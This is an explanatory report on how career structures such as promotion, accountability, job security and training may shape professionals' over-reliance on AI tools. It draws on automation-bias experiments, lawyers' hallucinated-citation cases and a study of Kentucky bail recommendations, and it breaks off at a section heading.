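# How career structures shape whether professionals over-rely on AI tools

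## What over-reliance is and which parts of a career might affect it

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting AI output that is wrong when a reasonable check would have caught the error. It occurs wherever professionals use AI, including in medicine, law and software. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly relied on six cases that a language model had invented. Searching for any of them would have exposed the mistake. Many other lawyers use the same tools and do search for the cases. It is an open question how much of this difference comes from their careers.

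Most explanations of over-reliance leave out careers. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, list factors such as flattering or over-confident language from the model, the design of the interface, and the user's limited attention and habits of mind, but none that belong to a career. Their paper also draws on earlier models in which reliance depends on how likely the AI seems to be right, how likely people think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. A career determines much of what a professional stands to gain or lose, so it could affect reliance. In this report, "career structure" means the rules and customs that govern promotion, pay, job security, blame and required training in a profession.

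The words "reasonable check" are meant to narrow the definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "over-reliance" for any acceptance of incorrect advice. That would include a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a scan when nothing in the scan, the notes or the patient contradicts it. No career incentive could have prevented that error, so this report excludes it. It is harder to say which checks are reasonable when time is short, and employers often decide how much time is available.

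Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or avoiding correct AI output that would have improved the work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. The two failures need to be considered together because correcting one can cause the other. If a hospital punished every mistake involving AI, for example, its doctors might start to ignore the AI.

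### Two kinds of error, and an experiment that separates them

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. It can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pilot fails to notice the plane drifting off its altitude because no alert sounds. It can also lead to commission errors, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

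Skitka measured both errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. The eight flights included 100 such events. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave directions for responding. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong directions for another six, so it was 94% reliable on each count.

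On the whole the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events in 100, and students without it to 83.7. But on the six events that the aid failed to flag, its users made no response at all to 2.44 on average, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. The events and the instruments were the same for both groups, so a general slackness about watching dials cannot explain the gap. The users also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (Commission errors have no comparison group, since nobody can obey an aid that is not there.)

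Removing the aid would therefore have been a poor remedy, since users would have given about five fewer correct responses in every 100. Their score of 88.7 was roughly what they would have achieved by always following the aid, which was correct in 88% of all events. They could have avoided many of the remaining errors by glancing at the gauges.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges tended to make more errors. That feeling had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. It predicted errors better than excessive faith in the aid, which does not explain the results very well because users put the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82%, well below the true figure, and followed it anyway. Skitka asked about responsibility only after the flights, in a group of about 40, so some students may have been explaining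 their mistakes to themselves. This finding is still the most relevant to careers, because careers assign responsibility, though the students were working for course credit and had no licence, client or promotion at risk.

The scores also don't show whether a student who obeyed a false directive had looked at the gauge first. Jovchevski and colleagues emphasize this difference. In what they call weak automation bias, people never consult the evidence that contradicts the machine, which is plausibly negligence. In strong automation bias, they are aware of the evidence and defer to the machine anyway. Careers might affect the two differently. A professional could check the gauge for fear of being caught out, yet ignore what it shows for fear of being blamed for disagreeing with the machine.

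### Why the share of advice followed does not measure carelessness

Employers can easily record how often their staff accept an AI's recommendations, but a high acceptance rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and staff can override it by making a decision that departs from its recommendation. Suppose too that overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer, and overriding right advice always produces a wrong one.

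If an AI tool gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong, someone who accepts them all makes 10 errors. Someone who overrides only six of the wrong answers follows the tool 94% of the time and makes four errors. Someone who overrides 10 answers at random follows it 90% of the time but makes about 18 errors, because on average they reject nine right answers and leave nine wrong ones in place. Ranking the three by how often they followed the AI would therefore make the person with the most errors look the most careful.

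Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this point a formal footing. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare three scores:

- R, the score of an ideal judge who has the same information;
- Rᵐ, the score of an ideal judge who must side with the AI exactly as often as the real person does;
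- B, the real person's score.

The gap R − Rᵐ is the loss from siding with the AI too often or too seldom. The gap Rᵐ − B is the loss from siding with it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. (They also divide both gaps by the most that an ideal judge could gain over using only the AI or only the human.)

In the example, R is 100 if an ideal judge could have spotted all 10 wrong answers. The person who accepts everything loses 10 cases, all because they override too rarely, and the selective checker loses four for the same reason. The random overrider overrides the AI in 10 cases, which is the right number, but loses 18 by choosing the wrong ones. Telling this person to trust the AI less would not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

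The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction in the research. In many experiments, people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet most of the errors researchers count are cases where people accepted wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

To identify over-reliance in a particular case, a researcher needs to know the right answer, the AI's answer and what the person would have answered unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. When the person's first answer matches the AI's, a researcher can't tell whether they relied on the AI, because they may have ignored it. This test is stricter than the definition above because it excludes people who never formed a view of their own, even if they could easily have checked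 the advice. Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the advice, which ordinary work often does not, so experiments designed this way may understate how much over-reliance occurs in offices and hospitals.

Much of the available evidence does not show whether anyone accepted a wrong answer that they could have caught. Surveys of AI use measure how many professionals use it, and trust questionnaires measure attitudes. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether the agreement was appropriate. They also found that 20 of the 22 recruited novices. This is a serious gap for a question about careers, because novices recruited for a study have no professional standing to protect.

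### Four parts of a career

Career structure is too broad to test as a single factor. It can be divided into what counts toward promotion, who sees errors and what consequences follow, how secure the job is, and what training continues after qualification.

Promotion matters because checking takes time. If a firm promotes people for the number of files they close, employees who carefully check each AI draft hurt their own chances of promotion. Visible errors, by contrast, encourage checking. Some mistakes surface within seconds, but others, such as a tumour missed on a scan, may take years to appear or never be traced to anyone. In their review, Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more to them; for example, people take more care over an email to a boss than over judging the mood of a tweet.

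Job security could reduce over-reliance or increase it, because people who are hard to dismiss are freer both to contradict an AI tool and to skip checking its output. Training affects whether someone can spot a wrong answer, though its effect may depend on the type of error. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

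Airline pilots in the United States show how these parts can combine. Promotion follows a seniority system written into union contracts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Airline and Commercial Pilots*, so a captain gains no rank by looking decisive or by working fast. Seniority governs job losses too: ATP Flight School's *Airline Pilots* notes that airlines furlough the most junior pilots first. Errors are unusually visible, because many airlines analyse data recorded on normal flights. Staff can also report their own mistakes to a programme that, as the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) describes it, responds with correction instead of punishment. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates American aviation.)

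Testing, by contrast, continues throughout a captain's career. Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, require a captain to pass a check on a real route and a separate proficiency check every 12 months. Every six months, the captain must also complete either a proficiency check or an approved simulator course. A pilot who fails a proficiency check may not fly for the airline until passing one.

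The table compares pilots with four other jobs. The entries for those four describe common American arrangements in general terms, and the details vary by state, hospital and firm.

| Job | What promotion counts | Who sees errors, and what they cost | Job security | Continuing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Seniority | Flight-data analysts and safety staff; often correction, not punishment | Strong for senior pilots, weak for new ones | Regular checks; no flying after a failed one |
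| Hospital doctor | Clinical standing; research too in teaching hospitals | Colleagues, patients and courts; malpractice claims, loss of hospital privileges | Usually strong once qualified | Course credits; periodic assessment for specialists |
| Elected US judge | Votes and political backing | Appeal courts, press and voters; reversal or defeat | Firm until the next election | Course hours, seldom with a test |
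| Solo lawyer | No ladder; clients and referrals | Opponents, judges and clients; sanctions, lawsuits, discipline | Only as good as the flow of clients | Course hours, seldom with a test |
| Consultant | Reviews by seniors, client work, sales | Managers and clients, though bad advice is hard to trace | Weak where firms dismiss people they do not promote | No licence; whatever the firm provides |

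Comparing whole professions cannot show which part of a career affects over-reliance. If pilots turned out to check AI better than consultants do, the cause might be the regular tests, the seniority system or the flight data. It might also be the work itself, because a pilot can compare an alert with a gauge in a second or two, while a consultant has no similar way to check a forecast of next year's sales. The most useful studies would change one part of a career, keep the work the same and count the errors. Very few studies do this, which is one reason why four competing explanations remain.

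One account is that professionals who must answer for their errors check more. A cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers gives this some support. Pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, although accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Another account is that following the machine protects professionals' careers by giving them reputational cover, meaning protection from blame for having followed a recommendation. A third is that relying on AI damages a reputation, so image concerns (worry about what others will infer from AI use about one's skill, effort or judgment) lead people to avoid it or hide that they use it. The fourth is that people do what promotion rewards, and check AI output carefully only where doing so helps them advance.

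## The case that people who answer for errors check more

A professional who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason to find it before anyone else does. Many professions rely on this incentive. Patients can sue doctors, courts can sanction lawyers and airlines can ground pilots. If the incentive also works when professionals use AI, over-reliance should be rarest where errors are quickly found and traced to a named person, who then faces consequences.

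A little arithmetic shows what the idea takes for granted. From the professional's own point of view, checking an AI's answer is worth the effort when

p × d × L > k

Here p is the professional's estimate of the chance that the answer contains an error a check would reveal. The chance that someone else will notice the error and trace it back to the professional is d, the resulting loss is L, and the cost of the check is k. Suppose a lawyer thinks that one in 50 AI citations is false, expects opponents to spot half of the false ones, and estimates the loss from being caught at $20,000. Each unchecked citation then has an expected loss of $200, far more than a few minutes of searching would cost. Courts and employers can raise d and L. But if a lawyer believes that the tool never invents cases, p is zero, and no fine is large enough to make checking seem worthwhile.

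### Experiments that made people accountable

The best-known experiment is a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. They told some participants in advance that they would have to answer for their performance. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants who had to answer for the quality of their decisions verified the aid's recommendations more often. The experiment counted omission and commission errors, so it is evidence about over-reliance and not just attitudes.

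In both versions that worked, people answered for results and did not have to explain how they had watched the instruments. That may have been enough because people in this research group's simulations could usually tell what to do by glancing at the gauges. Answering for results may achieve less in work that offers no such check.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper from the same group, found a similar pattern in a study of two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because people who see themselves as accountable may be more careful in other ways.

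*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 undergraduates, who did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Perhaps accountable students relied on the aid less when it was less reliable. The sample was small, though, with about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability.

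Little other research of this kind exists. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, looked for earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation and found two. Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with the partner. However, people who think nobody is recording their results may stop trying, so the difference could reflect slacking in one group as much as care in the other. The game also measured how people cooperated with a machine, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

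### Pilots, who were accountable already

All these experiments except perhaps Burdick's relied on students or other people with no career at stake. The cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers used professional pilots. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors, but accountability that the experimenters imposed was not associated with more checking.

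One explanation supports the idea that careers matter. A pilot has a licence, a record and regular tests, so being told by an experimenter that they are accountable adds almost nothing to the pressure they already feel. Even students may feel some of this pressure. Kupfer and colleagues note that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found responsibility hard to manipulate because participants in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway. On this reading, the pilots checked because years in the profession had made them feel accountable.

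But the same result would appear if more conscientious pilots both felt more accountable and checked more. It could also appear because catching the automation's errors made pilots feel more responsible for the flight. The researchers made the comparison after the fact, so it can't separate these possibilities. A better test would take pilots from airlines that treat errors differently, put them through the same simulated flights and count their mistakes.

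Mosier and colleagues also noticed that the pilots, when describing how they had made their decisions, tended to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been present. A pilot could therefore sincerely describe a careful check that never happened, which makes it harder to hold professionals to account by asking them to explain themselves. Recorded flight data would expose the mistake, but few other professions keep such a record.

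### Telling people that they are responsible

Employers who introduce an AI tool often remind staff that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether such a reminder makes people check the tool's output. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, played human-resources staff. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and each participant had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. They did this for two jobs, head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility.

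The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it did not recognise the title "Magister", a university degree. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check the relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data-protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. The researchers told its members that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

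The warning raised only some measures of checking, and the reminder of responsibility had no detectable effect. In the first task, people who read only the basic description opened an average of 8.3 of the detailed pages on applicants' education, abilities and personality. Those who had read the warning opened 15.2, and those who had read about their responsibility opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the first group. No group chose significantly better applicants than the others, and all three averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 right choices out of five.

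Both groups had instructions to verify, so an order to check can't explain why the warned group checked more. What the warning added was a reason to expect mistakes. In terms of the arithmetic above, it raised p. The reminder of responsibility was meant to raise L, but a student who picked the wrong marketing manager lost nothing. (The questions about their reasoning never came, either.)

This experiment is only weak evidence against the account. About 30 people read each version of the instructions, and responsibility could plausibly have led people to open anywhere from about four fewer detailed pages to about eight more. That range includes an effect as large as the warning's. Scores were also high in every group, which left little room for improvement. They measured how many suitable applicants people chose, not how often the dashboard's planted errors misled them, so the study is better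 evidence about checking than about over-reliance. People who opened more detailed pages did tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second.

Skitka found a similar result when students were only required to check. In the experiment where lessons about automation bias reduced commission errors, one group learned only that they could verify the aid's directives, and another learned that they must. Out of six false directives, students who learned they could verify followed 3.84 on average, and those who learned they must followed 3.31, a difference too small to be reliable. Students who had the lessons about automation bias followed 2.59. Showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside every directive, as the experiment did for half of all participants, made no difference.

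### Answering for the method or for the result

Before AI tools were common, psychologists had studied at length why accountability helps in some settings and does nothing in others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on a wide range of judgments and choices, and treated it as an open question whether accountability would weaken a given bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. According to Wilkins, they found that accountability usually helped most when people did not know their audience and learned before deciding that they would be held accountable.

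The timing matters because people who have already committed to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it. The audience also matters, since people who know what it wants to hear can say that without thinking further. If they don't know, they have to imagine what a critic might object to, and may find the weak points in their own reasoning. A radiologist who expects questions from an unfamiliar colleague has to prepare to explain either following the AI or not following it. The manager who bought the system is much less likely to ask why the radiologist followed it.

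These conditions are not enough. The participants in Kupfer's responsibility group knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves, and nobody told them what answer the researchers favoured, but they did not check significantly more than the others.

Lerner and Tetlock's review also distinguished process accountability, which means having to justify how a decision was reached, from outcome accountability, which means being judged only on how the decision turned out. Most workplaces mix the two. A law firm uses process accountability when it asks an associate to show that she opened every case she cited, while a client who leaves after losing at trial is using outcome accountability.

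*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarises laboratory work that mostly favours process accountability. People who have to justify their methods search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities more accurately than people who are judged on results. They are also less likely to persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists have suggested that this is because outcome accountability can cause enough stress to make thinking rigid, and because it gives people no guidance on how to get the right answer.

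Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this distinction may explain their result, since earlier research had found that responsibility for the process improves performance and responsibility for the outcome does not. The explanation fits awkwardly, because they told participants both that they were responsible for the decision, which is about the outcome, and that they would have to explain their reasoning, which is about the process. Patil and colleagues also point out, perhaps more usefully here, that small changes of wording, such as "you will be required to explain" in place of "we ask that you explain", can turn a request into a demand, and that people react badly to controls that imply they are lazy or incompetent. People may see an instruction that cites a law and refers to an obligation as that kind of control.

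The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. In three studies of judgments based on several cues, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that it consistently improved judgment in relatively simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to more complex ones. The complex tasks were "configural", meaning that people had to judge the cues as a pattern instead of weighing them one by one. Looking up a citation is a simple check, while deciding whether an AI's diagnosis fits a patient with four interacting illnesses is closer to a configural task.

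Time may also matter, because most laboratory studies last a single session, whereas a career gives people years to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament that asked participants up to 137 questions about world events. Forecasters who were accountable for both their methods and their results were more accurate than those accountable for their methods alone. Accountability for methods did, however, make people better at passing on useful knowledge to others. None of the forecasters was checking an AI, so the study bears on over-reliance only indirectly, but it suggests that a profession would lose some accuracy if it examined people's methods and ignored whether they turned out to be right.

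### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

If the prospect of blame makes people check their work, the effect should be easy to see among lawyers who file documents in court. Finding out whether a cited case exists takes minutes, and the opposing side has good reason to look. The judge can publicly penalize the lawyer who signed the document, and the penalty can follow that lawyer for years. A citation to an invented case is also an unusual kind of error, because the bad result itself shows that nobody looked the case up.

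Yet lawyers keep filing such citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, maintains a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, meaning false material that an AI produced. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, took from it 114 American cases in which lawyers or their staff were at fault, with court orders dating from June 2023 to October 2025. Most of these incidents are over-reliance in the strict sense. (A few may not be, since the sample includes filings where the court or the opponent only suspected AI, and some of the errors were misdescriptions of real cases, which take longer to catch.)

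The 114 known cases in a little over two years don't show that sanctions fail. American lawyers file so many documents that this number could mean nearly all of those who use AI check its citations. The database gained dozens of cases after July 2024, when the American Bar Association published a formal opinion warning about these tools, but that growth is also inconclusive because lawyers' use of AI was spreading over the same period. Testing whether sanctions deter lawyers would require comparing the share of AI-assisted filings that contain false citations before and after lawyers in a given court learned of a penalty.

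Five lawyers appear in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one of them appears in four within 30 days. These repeat offenses don't necessarily show indifference to punishment, because courts take time to respond, and the lawyer with four cases had probably filed some of the later documents before the first rebuke arrived.

In many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. These lawyers had a great deal to lose and a good chance of being caught, but they put p, the chance of an error, close to zero. Similarly, Kupfer's participants checked more after a warning about errors but not after a reminder of their duty. However, a lawyer facing sanctions has good reason to claim ignorance whether or not it is true, and the claim becomes harder to believe with each year of publicity.

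### Are small firms really worse?

Pfefferkorn found that small practices made up 90% of the 129 firms or government bodies in the 114 cases, some of which involved lawyers from more than one office. Of the 129, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Eleven were larger firms, two of which had more than 1,000 lawyers, and the remaining two were government offices.

Small offices may have most of the incidents simply because they write most of the country's court documents. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. The analysis does not show whether lawyers in small offices are more careless, because it does not include how many lawyers work in offices of each size or how many of them go to court.

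The table shows how much depends on this missing figure. It leaves out the two government offices and compares the 116 small offices with the 11 larger firms under different assumptions about who writes lawyers' AI-assisted court documents.

| Assumed share of AI-assisted court documents from offices of up to 25 lawyers | Rate of known incidents, compared with larger firms |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7 times as high |
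| 80% | 2.6 times as high |
| 91% | About the same |
| 95% | A little over half as high |

The number of lawyers at each firm size would be only a rough guide to the right row. Many lawyers in large firms negotiate deals and never file anything in court, while some solo lawyers mostly draft wills. Counting court filings by firm size would be better, and counting only those that used AI would be better still.

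If the rate does turn out to be higher in small offices, the simplest version of the account would be hard to defend, because few professionals are more exposed than a solo lawyer, who signs every document and has no partner to share the blame. Several other explanations are possible, and they have different implications for careers.

One plausible explanation is that a solo lawyer has no colleague to read the draft, but a second person does not always catch errors. In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors as 48 students who flew alone, although both members of each pair were responsible for watching the instruments. The comparison with a law firm is loose. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and watched the same screen at the same moment, whereas a senior lawyer reads a finished draft and has time to question it. But in some of Pfefferkorn's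 cases, one firm drafted a document and another filed it with the false citations still in it.

Workload is another explanation. The lawyers in these cases describe heavy caseloads, unreliable junior staff or co-counsel, illness and caring for relatives. A large firm can have a junior employee check citations, while a solo lawyer has to make time to do it, often in the evening, so k in the arithmetic above is higher for the solo lawyer. If so, making checking easier might do more good than making sanctions more severe.

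Small offices may also use cheaper tools. Court records identify the tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. Some version of ChatGPT appears in 18 of those, while specialised legal research products from Westlaw appear in six and those from LexisNexis in three. But ChatGPT may lead simply because so many people use it. Paying for a specialised service would not have removed the problem. Pfefferkorn cites research by Stanford colleagues who found high rates of hallucination in legal tools that their makers had advertised as free of it.

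Finally, the database contains only errors that someone caught. A large firm defending a company can pay a junior lawyer to look up every case in the other side's brief, while a solo lawyer facing a large firm may not have the time. False citations from small offices would then be caught more often even if large firms made them just as often. This might also help explain why plaintiffs' lawyers account for 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers for 31%, although Pfefferkorn's figures don't show how often a small office faced a large one.

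People who represent themselves also complicate the argument. When Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's database, it held 160 American cases involving them, more than the number involving lawyers. They have no licence or professional reputation to protect, which fits the idea that careers encourage checking. But they may have a home or the custody of a child at stake, which is a stronger reason for care than most lawyers have in any single case. They also lack training and a paid research service, and often don't know that a confident answer with a case number could be made up.

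### Judges who cannot easily lose their jobs

US federal judges hold office for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. If people checked their work mainly out of fear for their careers, these judges would have less reason to check than almost anyone else in a courtroom. In July 2025 two federal trial judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. The judges later wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used AI tools and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

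Two rulings prove very little, because hundreds of federal trial judges issue many thousands of orders a year, and nobody knows how many involve AI or how many contain errors that the parties missed or chose not to mention. Lawyers may well hesitate to tell a judge who is still deciding their case that the last order cited something that doesn't exist. A fair comparison with practising lawyers, or with state judges who have to win elections, would need the rate of false citations in each group's AI-assisted documents.

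It would also have to establish whose career matters. The judges had life tenure, but the people who used the AI were a law clerk and a student intern. Both held temporary posts that ambitious young lawyers compete for, where a judge's good opinion can shape the rest of a career. They had strong reasons to avoid an embarrassing mistake, but they may have assumed that someone more senior would catch it.

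## The case that following the machine protects a career

Fear of blame gives professionals a reason to check an AI's answer, but it can also give them a reason to accept an answer they doubt. If they follow a recommendation and are wrong, they can defend themselves by pointing to the recommendation, whereas if they override it and are wrong, they have to explain the mistake alone. If following bad advice hurts a career less than wrongly overriding good advice, professionals who worry about promotion or re-election will, on this account, follow the machine more often than the evidence warrants.

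Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Let q be the professional's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, F the personal cost of a mistake made by following it, and O the personal cost of a mistake made by overriding it. If exactly one of the two choices is right, following has an expected cost of q × F and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × O. Overriding is the safer choice for the professional only when

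q > O / (F + O)

If wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it do equal harm to a career, people do whatever they think is more likely to be right. If wrongly overriding it does twice as much harm, they override only when they think the chance that the AI is wrong is above two thirds. A doctor who thought the AI had a 60% chance of being wrong would still follow it. Warning this doctor that AI makes mistakes would achieve little, because the doctor already thinks the AI is probably wrong.

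If a check proves that the AI is wrong, however, q is 1 and overriding is safe. Cover should therefore matter most in work where doubt remains even after a careful check, such as predicting what a person will do.

### How cover could change a bail decision

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) applies the argument to American judges who set bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Albright calls it "harsh" to require money and "lenient" not to. Albright's model assumes that judges care only about how their decisions affect their reputations.

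A lenient decision can go wrong in public, because the defendant may miss a court date or be arrested again. The mistake in a harsh decision usually stays hidden, since nobody can find out whether a person who sat in jail would have behaved well outside. Detaining people still has some cost to the judge. The judge is lenient when

risk of misconduct × cost of misconduct < chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detention

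Suppose that everyone who has to post money stays in jail, and that misconduct costs the judge 5 units and detention costs 1. Releasing a defendant with a 30% risk of misconduct then has an expected cost of 1.5, so the judge requires money. The cut-off is a risk of 20%. Now suppose the judge receives a recommendation to release the defendant, and that this cover halves the cost of misconduct to 2.5. Releasing the same defendant has an expected cost of 0.75, so the judge does it. The cut-off has moved to 40%, though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant. (If only half of the people who had to post money stayed in jail, the cut-offs would be 10% and 20%.)

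Based on the model, one could test whether a recommendation influences judges by informing them or by protecting them if they make a visible mistake. When judges already know a defendant's risk level, they learn nothing new about the risk from a recommendation based entirely on that level. If the recommendation works only by informing them, it should therefore change no decisions. If it makes a visible mistake less damaging to them, they should become more lenient toward the defendants it applies to and treat everyone else as before.

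### What happened in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's law came close to being this test. Court staff there scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using a checklist of 12 questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An officer then described the case to the judge by telephone and could mention the risk level but not the score.

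A law meant to reduce the jail population took effect in June 2011. It recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. The risk scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but before the law judges had been lenient in only about a third of cases, so following the recommendation would have meant being lenient much more often.

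Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and made two comparisons. The first compared the change in lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants over the same months, which removes the influence of anything that affected all defendants alike. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points in the groups with a recommendation, from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%.

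The second comparison was between defendants who scored 13 and those who scored 14. Their predicted risk was almost the same, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation in their favour. The judge might also hear "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and defendants with 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient decisions from the later one. That left 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% on a rate of 16%.

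These first estimates may be too high, because the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, a discussion that had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they now heard that a defendant was only a moderate risk. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

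| Border | What differs across it | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | Risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | Risk label, felony record and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

If judges had always heard the labels, the gap at the lower border should have been the same before and after the law. It was about 80% as large before, which suggests that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases. (An earlier draft, Albright (2024), estimated an increase of 50%.) The correction is rough because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the change at the lower border was not statistically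 significant.

Albright also found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people who had a score of zero and faced only misdemeanour charges. This is difficult to explain if recommendations only pass on information, because a judge hardly needs a label to see that such a defendant is low-risk.

### Other reasons the judges might have complied

The Kentucky records contain judges' decisions but not their motives, so they do not directly show that judges sought cover. Some judges may have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have treated release as the new default because departing from it meant giving a reason. Both explanations, like cover, predict more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones. The evidence is therefore much stronger against the pure information theory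 than for cover in particular. One version of Albright's abstract says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

Albright offers some anecdotes suggesting that following a recommendation shields officials from blame. According to one press report, judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail given to a defendant who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Both stories suggest that the public is harder on officials who depart from a recommendation, although a few well-known cases can't show how common this is.

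For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions. The judges faced heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties, and public scrutiny. This is good evidence that judges value scores as a justification, but a judge who has already decided to be strict and cites the score only when it agrees is not relying on it.

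Esthappan also cites Stevenson's evaluation, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments later fell as sharply as it had risen, while bureaucratic support for the tool faded. This would fit the idea that judges followed the tool to protect themselves from blame, since it would protect them less once the officials behind a recommendation stopped defending it. The decline would also fit a simpler explanation, that judges drifted back to their old habits.

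A stronger test would vary how exposed people are to blame while keeping the recommendation the same. Elections do this to some extent. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. However, detention may be the safer choice for a candidate whatever the algorithm recommends.

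### Using an algorithm to justify an estimate

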